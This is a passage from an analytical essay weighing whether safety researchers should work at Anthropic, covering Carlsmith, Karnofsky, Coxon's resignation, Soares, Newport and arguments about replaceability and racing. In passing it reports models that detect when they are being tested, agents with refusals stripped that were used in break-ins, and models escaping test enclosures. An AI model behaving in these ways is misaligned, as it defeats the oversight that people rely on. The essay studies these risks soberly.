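In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith defended taking a job at Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, while conceding much of what the company's critics say. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote about how AI might come to seek power. He was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have.

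He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has "a serious chance" of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

He also believes neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows relies on luck or on AIs finding the solution, and working through it for much of a year made him more pessimistic. The AIs would have to make huge scientific advances quickly, in a field where researchers cannot learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. People would find it increasingly hard to check the results, and some of the AIs might be working against them.

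Carlsmith rejects one common defence of the firm, that AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. He says that even someone who cares only about people alive today would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research advances.

A rough calculation supports him. About 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence prevented all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.75% of the people now living. Extinction would kill all of them, so the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the extra year would need to remove only about a thirteenth of it. Amodei hopes for much more than that from a year or two of alignment research,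 so his urgency about curing disease is no argument against slowing down.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways instead". He notes that people can abuse this reasoning, for example if their real motive is to be part of the action. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company now aiming at superintelligence would be allowed to continue. He supports what he calls capability restraint, meaning enforceable limits that stop everyone from building superintelligence until they understand far better how to do so safely. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, or that people worried about AI should refuse to work there.

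His reasons for joining are more modest than Amodei's reasons for building. He thought the job might be the best way for him to help, and he believed his background suited him to work on the constitution. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he also expected to learn a lot by working inside one.

He raises a good objection to his own project, which is that writing better instructions for AIs will not help much if most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey them. He gives this some weight, but answers that an obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. The constitution may also affect whether people can use AI to seize power.

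He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". The AI industry looks worse to him when he imagines it without the company, but he warns that this comparison can mislead if it leaves out what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of defences that rely on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

He says this is "not a decisive crux" for whether he should work there. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. He knows people doing valuable safety work at institutions he thinks are more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and his impression is that Hubinger and Ethan Perez do such work at Anthropic. Working at a harmful institution might still be wrong for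 some other reason, even for someone who does good there. On that question, he relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that it is right for at least some of the people he knows.

This separates two defences that are easily confused. Someone defending the firm has to show that the world is safer because Anthropic builds frontier models, while someone defending only their job has to show that their own work helps, given the firm as it is. The second defence works much better for some jobs than for others. If Anthropic does harm mainly by speeding AI up, a pretraining researcher such as Coxon contributes directly to that harm and can hardly justify the job without also justifying the firm. Coxon could therefore have agreed fully with Carlsmith's essay and still resigned, while Hubinger, in an alignment job, could have agreed with it and stayed.

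Carlsmith grants several objections to safety researchers joining AI companies:

- They may be able to do more for capability restraint from outside, since the companies have strong reasons to resist it. He thinks technical safety work is needed as well, and that companies can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger.
- Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety. He mostly accepts that he is making this worse.
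- An employer may limit what its staff say and gradually change what they think. He agreed that Anthropic would approve only his public writing about his work there, and counts being unable to write as he wishes as a strong reason to leave.
- The public may take his presence as an endorsement. He wrote the essay partly to prevent this, saying that he does not endorse all of the company's conduct and will not feel obliged to defend it.

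One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Most of Carlsmith's concessions are about whether anyone should be building superintelligence, but his conclusion is about what he should do while people are building it. The commenter's better point was that Carlsmith could instead work towards an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith says that he might do more good elsewhere, and that this is the most likely reason he would leave, but he does not explain how he compared the options. He explains why taking the job could be right but does not fully show that it was his best choice.

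The narrower defence also leaves staff freer to oppose their employer's goals. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. He answered that he wanted to think through the condition about public support, and might still sign.

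### Whether the rivals want to slow down

Both defences assume that rivals would build superintelligence anyway. Holden Karnofsky has argued for that premise more directly than anyone else at Anthropic. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board for four years and joined Anthropic in early 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he says he is not a neutral party. He gives his fullest account in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025.

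Karnofsky accepts the warning. He called the situation terrifying and rated humanity's handling of it close to 0 out of 10. He said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development and require a strong case for safety before anyone went further.

Karnofsky disagrees with people who compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma. In that puzzle, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. After Coxon resigned, The Next Web similarly described the AI companies as being in "a trap" in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. On this view, a company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky accepts the moral principle behind it, that people ought to do what would make the world better if everyone who thought like them did it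 too, and he uses littering as an example.

But he told 80,000 Hours that this is "not at all what's going on in AI". He said too many developers don't believe in the risks, or don't mind taking them, and don't want to slow down. If Anthropic withdrew, they would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting ambitious staff. He thought that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, development would slow only slightly and the overall result would be bad. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for not wanting Anthropic to shut down alone. He argues that it makes little sense to act as you wish everybody would when some of the others will charge ahead regardless.

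Karnofsky admitted that he would "have egg on [his] face" if most developers turned out to be secretly longing to slow down. He said it would surprise him if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China. Karpf reports that fourteen months later, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan for pacing. Praising the plan did not slow either man down, and their response is not evidence about Zuckerberg or China. But it makes Karnofsky's premise that most developers don't want to slow down less secure than it was in 2025, because it suggests that some of them might accept a common limit.

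Assuming the race will continue, Karnofsky thinks a competitive company can reduce the risk in ways that others cannot. It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough that rivals adopt them. He compares this to solar power, which took years of costly research before it could compete with coal. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for stopping people from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. They took a lot of work to make effective, and then more to make affordable. A competitive company can also attract staff by behaving responsibly, which Amodei calls a race to the top. And because many people use its models, it can report publicly on how powerful AI is behaving, which is useful even if no rival follows its example.

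His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the most reckless company might decide the outcome, however careful the others were. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Police, for example, have to follow rules that criminals ignore, yet most countries keep order. If careful companies ran most of the world's AI, their systems could help detect and stop dangerous ones. He acknowledged that this works only if the reckless companies are behind. His case therefore gives careful developers a strong reason to stay ahead, which the founding argument did not. His case would also fail if a small amount of badly aligned AI could do irreparable damage before the rest could respond, which he considers possible but not the most likely outcome.

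### Why safety researchers want frontier models

Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith could all study AI safety elsewhere. Whether they would do it as well there depends on how much they need the newest models, and in 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons to think they do.

Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. A model that cannot plan, for example, cannot carry out a plan to deceive its developers. Some safety methods also work only on large models, because weaker models do them badly. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and in debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. Researchers also need to know whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next. If large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to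 produce convincing evidence of it.

Outsiders can still do a lot. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that other organisations were doing "amazing work", and that nonprofits have a neutrality that companies lack. He said he joined Anthropic partly because his marriage meant nobody would see him as neutral anywhere. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face break-in draws on an investigation by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would let researchers study unreleased models and how developers train them without working for the companies.

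Access of that kind lets outsiders inspect a model, but somebody at the company still has to alter the training, protect the model from sabotage and write its constitution. Karnofsky likes working inside because he can try out a "harebrained idea", find a hundred ways it fails and fix them until it is cheap enough to use. An outsider can recommend a safety measure, but usually cannot take it through all those steps. The objection that safety work can be done outside is therefore much stronger against people who test and study models than against those who build safety into them.

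Even where researchers need frontier models, the world may not need Anthropic, since OpenAI also has frontier models and employs safety researchers. Anthropic answered in 2023 that the work requires an institution that prioritizes safety as well as having large models, so the argument again depends on how the company behaves.

The case for access has also changed since then. When models were too weak to show the most worrying behaviour, researchers could argue they needed better ones. If Amodei is right that today's models are a gold mine, researchers already have plenty to study. They still have a reason to work at the firms that have those models, but less reason to want the next generation of models soon.

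### If the premises fail

If no amount of care could make superintelligence safe, a defender of the firm could no longer justify its main business, because Anthropic said in 2023 that nobody should develop very advanced AI in that case, and Amodei says the company would stop. The race to the top would not help, since companies would be competing over precautions that could not work. Researchers who test models for danger could still defend their jobs, because they would be producing the evidence needed to persuade everyone else to stop, but there would be little point in designing a good character for a system nobody could control.

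If rivals were willing to slow down together, the defence of the firm would be weaker. Anthropic could keep building at the agreed pace, but it could no longer use its competitors as a reason to go faster. Racing would be wrong by Karnofsky's own principle about littering. A safety researcher could still stay, and might have more to do, since slowing down is meant to give alignment research time to catch up.

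If Anthropic turned out to be doing more harm than good, Amodei would lose his justification for the company, but Carlsmith might still be able to justify working there. He says his defence does not depend on the company doing good overall. He would have to be much surer of the value of his own work, though, because it would have to outweigh whatever he added to the firm's ability to do harm. If outsiders could do the same work just as well, this defence would fail too.

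None of the three men has said exactly what evidence would change his mind about the firm. Amodei does not say what would convince him that AI cannot be built safely. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may at some point need to drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would, but he does not describe the conditions in his essay. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would want no further part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act, and he said he could not draw "a line in the sand". Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that evidence of the worst case might be "sudden and hard to spot".

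## The case for leaving the firm

Coxon did not wait for evidence of that kind. He expected competition to make companies careless and did not think a private company should decide whether to continue. Some other critics of the people who stayed accept that building AI might be defensible but do not think Anthropic has earned that defence. Others doubt that AI will ever be so dangerous, but think anyone who expects it to be should stop building it.

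### Coxon's reasons

Coxon gave several interviews in the days after he resigned. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said the development of AI did not look very different from *Terminator*. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Gonzales (2026) cites an interview with WIRED and writes that Coxon had decided the race was moving too fast for him to stay in it. According to Axios, his breaking point was that models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved, while companies were under pressure to win.

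A company in that position, he said, might cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". This can happen without anyone deciding to be reckless. Checking a model takes time, and a company loses more ground with each week of checking when a rival may be about to overtake it. Models that can detect when they are being tested also need longer and cleverer checks, so the company needs more time for oversight just as it feels able to spare less.

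Coxon had seen no such compromise in his four months at Anthropic, but Zarkesh (2026), who spent nearly two years there, describes several. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* explains why Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team, left around the end of August, shortly before Coxon. Zarkesh thinks good intentions helped wear down the company's caution. If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems good for the world, so a safety measure that might lose it the lead seems risky. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case for such a measure had to be.

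The letter's examples include Anthropic's move from staying near the frontier to pushing it forward, and its withdrawal of the promise to pause alone under certain conditions. Another is its reversal of a decision to stop offering zero data retention, under which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer does with its models. These changes are public, but the explanation for them is Zarkesh's own, and a company might have other reasons to give way to its customers on privacy.

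Zarkesh adds that the company has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because the more charitably its staff see OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own speed. Zarkesh believes this suspicion has held back cooperation, both between American companies and with China, and cites a recent sign that it may be misplaced. OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and are among the most closely guarded figures at frontier developers, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but grants that OpenAI may expect to gain from a pacing agreement based on this measure, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do.

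Coxon's other reason would apply even to a company that always stayed cautious. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who interviewed Coxon on the day he resigned, described it in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Coxon thought that competition and the race with China kept any company from building such AI safely, and that governments had to step in. He wanted the United States, China and other leading economies to agree on a coordinated slowdown if AI became too powerful. Ramkumar thought such an agreement was unlikely.

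Getting from that to resigning takes a further step. Nolan writes that Coxon called on other employees to follow his lead, but in the words she quotes he asks them to "call for different conditions", which they could do while keeping their jobs. For Coxon the step was short, because he could not keep making models more capable while believing that nobody should do so under these conditions.

Coxon had proposed pacing agreements and a temporary ban, so Emily Forlini was a little unfair when she complained in Fortune that he had not answered the most essential question, what people are supposed to do about the danger. But people who stay can make a better version of her complaint. A departing researcher can't bring about any of his proposals, and the American government was moving the other way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports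 that Trump administration officials had just persuaded the G20 countries to back lighter regulation of AI. The president had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." While governments hold back, only the companies can slow the race, and they are more likely to do it if people who want to slow down still work there.

They can also point out that the company's caution has grown in some ways as well as eroded in others. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recently bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. The company gave something up to do all this, which it would not have done if competition always won. But the measures are voluntary, and the company has withdrawn a voluntary safeguard before. These measures also don't answer Coxon's objection to a private company taking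 this gamble for everyone, because behaving well does not give a company the authority to take it.

### Whether Anthropic has earned its excuse

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for warning about superintelligence, made a different case in November. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, which he posted as So8res (2026), begins with what he calls the excuse of AI companies' leaders, that they can't stop the train but can race more safely than the competition. He is not sure whether that makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone's life, or whether earning billions in the process makes a difference. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence takes on an even greater one, "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*."

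The duty follows from the excuse. Suppose a ferry operator runs an unsafe boat and says that every other boat on the river is worse. If that is true, she may have a reason to keep sailing, but she should also be the first to ask for inspectors. If she lobbied for weak inspections or reassured her passengers about the crossing, they would have reason to doubt that she sailed because the other boats were worse. Soares can therefore criticise Anthropic without deciding whether it should exist. He asks how people would behave if they believed what its leaders say about the danger and the race.

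They would first be plain about the danger. In September the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares complains that Amodei turned to which company Coxon had been criticising, and came nearest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Hubinger had answered the same question in one sentence, with a number. Amodei may sincerely hold a lower estimate, since he thinks the right choices could make the risk very small. In the same month he was also publicly urging the whole industry to slow down, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted people to feel safe. It is therefore fairer to complain that he avoided the word "extinction" than that he hid the danger.

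They would also want laws that bound them as well as everyone else. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz criticises a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices and that reached the press in October. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz answered that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

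Cimino's explanation is believable for a bill written before or just after Amodei's mid-September essay on pacing. It doesn't explain as well why a company that had warned of catastrophe for years would offer Congress a bill that might have left some states with weaker protection than they had. On this evidence, Anthropic was trying to change the circumstances but not doing everything it could.

Other critics doubt that the company is trying at all. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, issued in light of the company's public offering, say that it "is not a safe AI company", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for rules that serve itself. They include both Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI should advance faster, so the signatories evidently don't all agree about the danger. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual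 goal for AI labs*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models within weeks of backing a slower pace, and concludes that people should ignore what the companies say about risk.

New releases are weak evidence, though. A company that releases a model in September may have trained it months earlier, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. A better test is whether a company starts its next large training run on schedule. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, about two weeks before Amodei's call to slow down. Zarkesh says Anthropic has delayed its next run.

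Anthropic also has a more practical reason to try to change the circumstances, since its own plan may fail otherwise. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it means to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research before going further. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that its models misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's, but expects the company's lead to be less than a month if nothing changes.

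Amodei has said that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If CA23 is right about the lead, being in front would give Anthropic less than a month of that time. The rest could come only from an agreement that also slowed its rivals. Anthropic would then need the agreement more than the lead, and should be willing to give up some of the lead to get one.

People who stay can reply that Soares sets a standard nobody could meet. No company does everything in its power about anything, and Anthropic has done more than its rivals to slow the race, some of it at a real sacrifice. This is a good answer to anyone who says the company's talk of danger is only marketing. But it does not fully earn the company its excuse, because being better than OpenAI is a much lower bar than the one Soares describes. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction when he says that one can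 be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

An alignment researcher, who has not chosen to build superintelligence, could accept Soares's whole argument and stay, provided they pushed the company to do more. Leaving would be right if they came to think that the company would never do enough, or that their presence was helping it avoid trying.

### If nobody can build it safely

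Soares takes a harder line in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded his institute. Engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, rather than by writing its inner workings, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process rewards a system for what it does in training, whatever its reasons, so it can end up with aims that match the intended ones only in the situations it was trained on. People evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners that taste sweet but provide none. A superintelligence might likewise satisfy its aims in ways unrelated to what its makers wanted, and it would have no particular reason to keep people alive.

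Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they cannot find out whether their methods work on a system capable of killing everybody until they build one. If the methods failed, nobody would be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, however careful the builder is. They want an international agreement to stop developing it.

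If they are right, there is no reason to run a safer competitor. Suppose the risk is 99% if the rivals race alone, 98% if a careful firm joins them, and 1% if everyone stops. Joining lowers the risk by one percentage point, while a general stop would lower it by 98. Staying out is then safer if it creates more than about a 1% chance that everyone stops. If the race instead carried a 20% risk and joining lowered it by two points, that chance would have to exceed 10.5%.

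The people who stay do not accept these figures. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% still allows a good chance of survival, and Amodei thinks the risk could become very small. Anthropic's critics do not all accept the book's thesis either. Goertzel (2026), who is also scathing about Amodei, calls it "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*.

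The disagreement is mostly about how much anyone can learn from weaker models. Amodei calls today's models a gold mine for alignment research. Coxon's report that models detect when someone is testing them supports the book's argument, since good behaviour in a test may not carry over to the one situation that matters. But researchers found this problem in models that could not yet do much with it, which is the kind of learning Amodei hopes for. Neither observation comes close to justifying a figure of 99%.

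Rejecting near-certainty is not enough to justify the firm, however, because people can arrive at an overall risk of 10% in different ways. Someone might think there is a one in ten chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and that otherwise alignment will turn out to be easy. For that person, a careful firm makes no difference to survival, because its care would be useless if the book is right and unnecessary if alignment is easy. Another person might think the problem is hard but solvable, and that a careful developer would succeed where a careless one would fail. Both could give the same estimate as Hubinger, but only the second has a reason to want Anthropic in the race. Mowshowitz similarly says that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if they are much harder.

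The claim that nobody can build superintelligence safely therefore defeats the defence of the firm only for people who believe that claim, and few of those who stay do. Those who stay still need to explain why they expect care to decide the outcome, which is harder given Hubinger's admission that there is no plan.

### Newport's narrower demand

The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to the exchange the day after Coxon resigned, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He does not expect today's methods to produce superintelligence, but he was appalled that people who do would say so publicly and carry on. He thought they could remove most of the danger by giving up one type of system.

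That system is a kind of agent. An ordinary program sends a language model a goal and a description of the current situation, asks what to do next, carries out the answer, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of its coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. But in the agents behind the summer's break-ins, developers had added hacking tools, removed the model's usual refusals, and put few or no limits on what the program would carry out. They then left the agents to run unsupervised, sometimes for days. Newport's solution is to stop making agents of this sort more powerful. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could do so "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", and he suspects they don't because they see these agents as the route to superintelligence.

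Newport takes Hubinger to be talking about agents like these, which is not quite right. In the follow-up post that Queally (2026) quotes, Hubinger's stated worry was recursive self-improvement, not present models. Agents would not need hacking tools to bring that about, but they would need access to the code and computers used to train AI models, and permission to work for a long time without a person checking each step.

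This matters to Newport's claim about revenue, for which he gives no figures. He is probably right about hacking agents that run with their safeguards off, because developers use those for tests and few customers would buy one. The claim is much less plausible for long-running agents in general. An agent is useful to a business partly because nobody has to watch it, so a company that required constant supervision would be selling a worse product.

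It is least plausible for agents that do AI research. In March, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, gave a coding agent a small language model and left it unsupervised for two days to improve the model's training (Fortune, 2026). He was then hired by Anthropic, where he was to build on that work. Customers don't pay for such experiments directly, but the company's future products may depend on them. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and investors who pay that much are paying for models it has not built yet.

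Stopping would therefore cost little revenue for the agents that have caused trouble so far, but a lot for the ones Hubinger fears. That weakens Newport's case for blaming ideology, because ordinary commercial motives would explain much of the decision to continue. But those motives don't justify the people he is criticising, because losing revenue is a poor reason to continue research that you think has a serious chance of killing everyone.

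The next day, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, and that self-improving AI is a story futurists have told since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The idea of self-improving AI has more support now than he acknowledges. Amodei considers self-improvement the main cause of the field's recent acceleration, and Nolan mentions that OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models on the day of Coxon's thread. But Newport's criticism of people who disagree with him can hold even if he is wrong about this, because he is asking them to act on their own forecast.

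One of his readers replied in a comment under the second essay that responsible companies have to test long-running agents to learn how to make them safe, because models already have these abilities and competitors, criminals and hostile states will use them. The reader added that Meta's models and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped from test enclosures, so the problem was not confined to two eccentric companies.

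That is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not excuse running them badly. Newport compares OpenAI's experiment to putting experimental self-driving cars on the motorway and hoping that one goes long enough without crashing to win a navigation challenge. No rival made Anthropic leave its tests connected to the internet, and a company can study a dangerous agent without giving it a way out. So Newport's complaint of negligence holds whether or not superintelligence is possible, and whatever rivals do.

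It is a weak reason to resign, since a researcher could address it by building better enclosures. His demand that believers stop work on the agents they fear is harder to meet from inside the company. The only plan Marks could describe relies on AI to align its successors. An AI that did this faster than people could follow would be a long-running, lightly supervised agent, so an alignment researcher who agreed to stop building such agents would have to give up that plan.

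## Does one firm or one employee make a difference?

Nearly every defence of the firm or its staff relies on one of two predictions. The first is that Anthropic could replace an alignment researcher who stopped working on the agents she fears. The second is that OpenAI would carry on if Anthropic stopped. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Even if both are true, the people and firms who join the race could still speed it up as a whole.

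### Chemical weapons and baked beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover 2003). It begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover finds this argument hard to fault if acts are judged by their consequences. He also points out that it would excuse working as a hired killer or a torturer, since somebody else will always be willing to do those jobs.

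Another excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate of a hundred. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

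Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it. If a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, calculates that each bandit's share is still a hundred beans, or one villager's lunch. The principle doesn't cover cases with a sharp cut-off, such as an election, where a vote either decides the result or has no effect on it.

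Each researcher who speeds up AI adds a little to the total effect, whereas a vote matters only if it decides the election. Suppose a thousand researchers together bring superintelligence forward by a year. Each one's share is almost nine hours. Nobody would notice that difference, but it is part of a change that could matter enormously, so a pretraining researcher can't excuse the work by saying that one person adds very little.

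But the principle does not refute the scientist's excuse. If one bandit had stayed at home and another man had taken his place, the villagers would have lost just as many beans. The scientist's case differs from the puzzling ones Kagan (2011) discusses, in which one person's act seems to make no difference whether or not others act too. His refusal would make no difference only because another applicant is waiting, so his excuse is only as strong as his prediction about that applicant.

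Even if the prediction is right, Glover says, the scientist should count the side effects. If he refuses, he can look for more useful work that the other applicants may not want to do. Taking the job makes weapons research a little more respectable among his colleagues, while openly refusing makes it a little less respectable and lets him campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped. But Glover admits that side effects aren't always decisive, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

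### Replacing an employee

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) applies the same idea to careers in general. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the charity would otherwise hire someone who saved nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. The same subtraction applies to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company that would otherwise have hired an equally polluting engineer, her decision adds nothing to the pollution. If she then gives much of her salary to good charities, some people are better off and nobody is worse off.

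MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill concludes that working for an immoral organisation is not always immoral.

MacAskill limits his conclusion to which career does the most good, not what anyone has a duty to do, and he rules out jobs such as contract killing. He also allows that someone with deep commitments against a trade, such as Bernard Williams's chemist, may have reasons of integrity to refuse a job even if someone else will take it.

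By this reasoning, if Anthropic could have hired someone as good as Coxon, his pretraining work did little harm and his resignation did little to slow the company down. Likewise, if Anthropic could replace Hubinger with an alignment researcher who was nearly as good, his staying adds only the difference between them. Treating pretraining researchers as interchangeable and alignment researchers as indispensable requires evidence that good alignment researchers are scarcer. Carlsmith's worry that Anthropic employs too large a share of the people working on AI safety suggests that they are.

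Schindler's method would also be a bad model for a worried pretraining researcher. Glover considers a scientist who takes the weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, and warns that someone who lies all day at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

Comparing an employee only with their replacement also leaves out the effect of taking the replacement away from other work. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect and argues that one has to add up the changes along the whole chain of replacements. If Anthropic fills a pretraining job with someone from OpenAI, OpenAI has a vacancy to fill, and the chain may end with a physicist who would otherwise have stayed out of AI. If Anthropic replaces an alignment researcher with someone from a nonprofit that tests its models, it keeps its alignment work going but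 weakens outside scrutiny.

MacAskill and Todd founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which later retreated from its early emphasis on replaceability. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable. It advises anyone in doubt to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. It also says that the claim that a job has little impact because someone else would do it needs a much more detailed analysis than people usually offer. Nobody has published such an analysis for researchers at Anthropic, so neither Coxon nor Hubinger can safely assume that his choice made almost no difference.

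### Replacing a firm

If Anthropic closed, many of its customers and researchers would probably go to OpenAI and Google. Other companies would still build frontier models, but there might not be another frontier developer that did as much safety research or argued as hard for a slower pace. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but still counts the policy influence that comes with commercial success in its favour.

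A defender of the firm needs to show that the harm would happen without it and the good would not. But the harm includes any speeding up of superintelligence. If Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two of alignment research, a company that brought superintelligence forward by a year could do terrible harm even if a rival built it. So the defence works only if, without the firm, somebody else would build superintelligence about as soon and no more safely.

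### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect the care that AI developers take. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

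A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams all choose the same level of safety, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

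- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own victory is worth *s* to it and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning in a rival's place gains it *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting corners until the loss equals the gain, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster in the model is zero.

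The table shows the results when μ and *e* are both 1. In this case, it makes no difference whether teams know only their own capabilities or everyone's.

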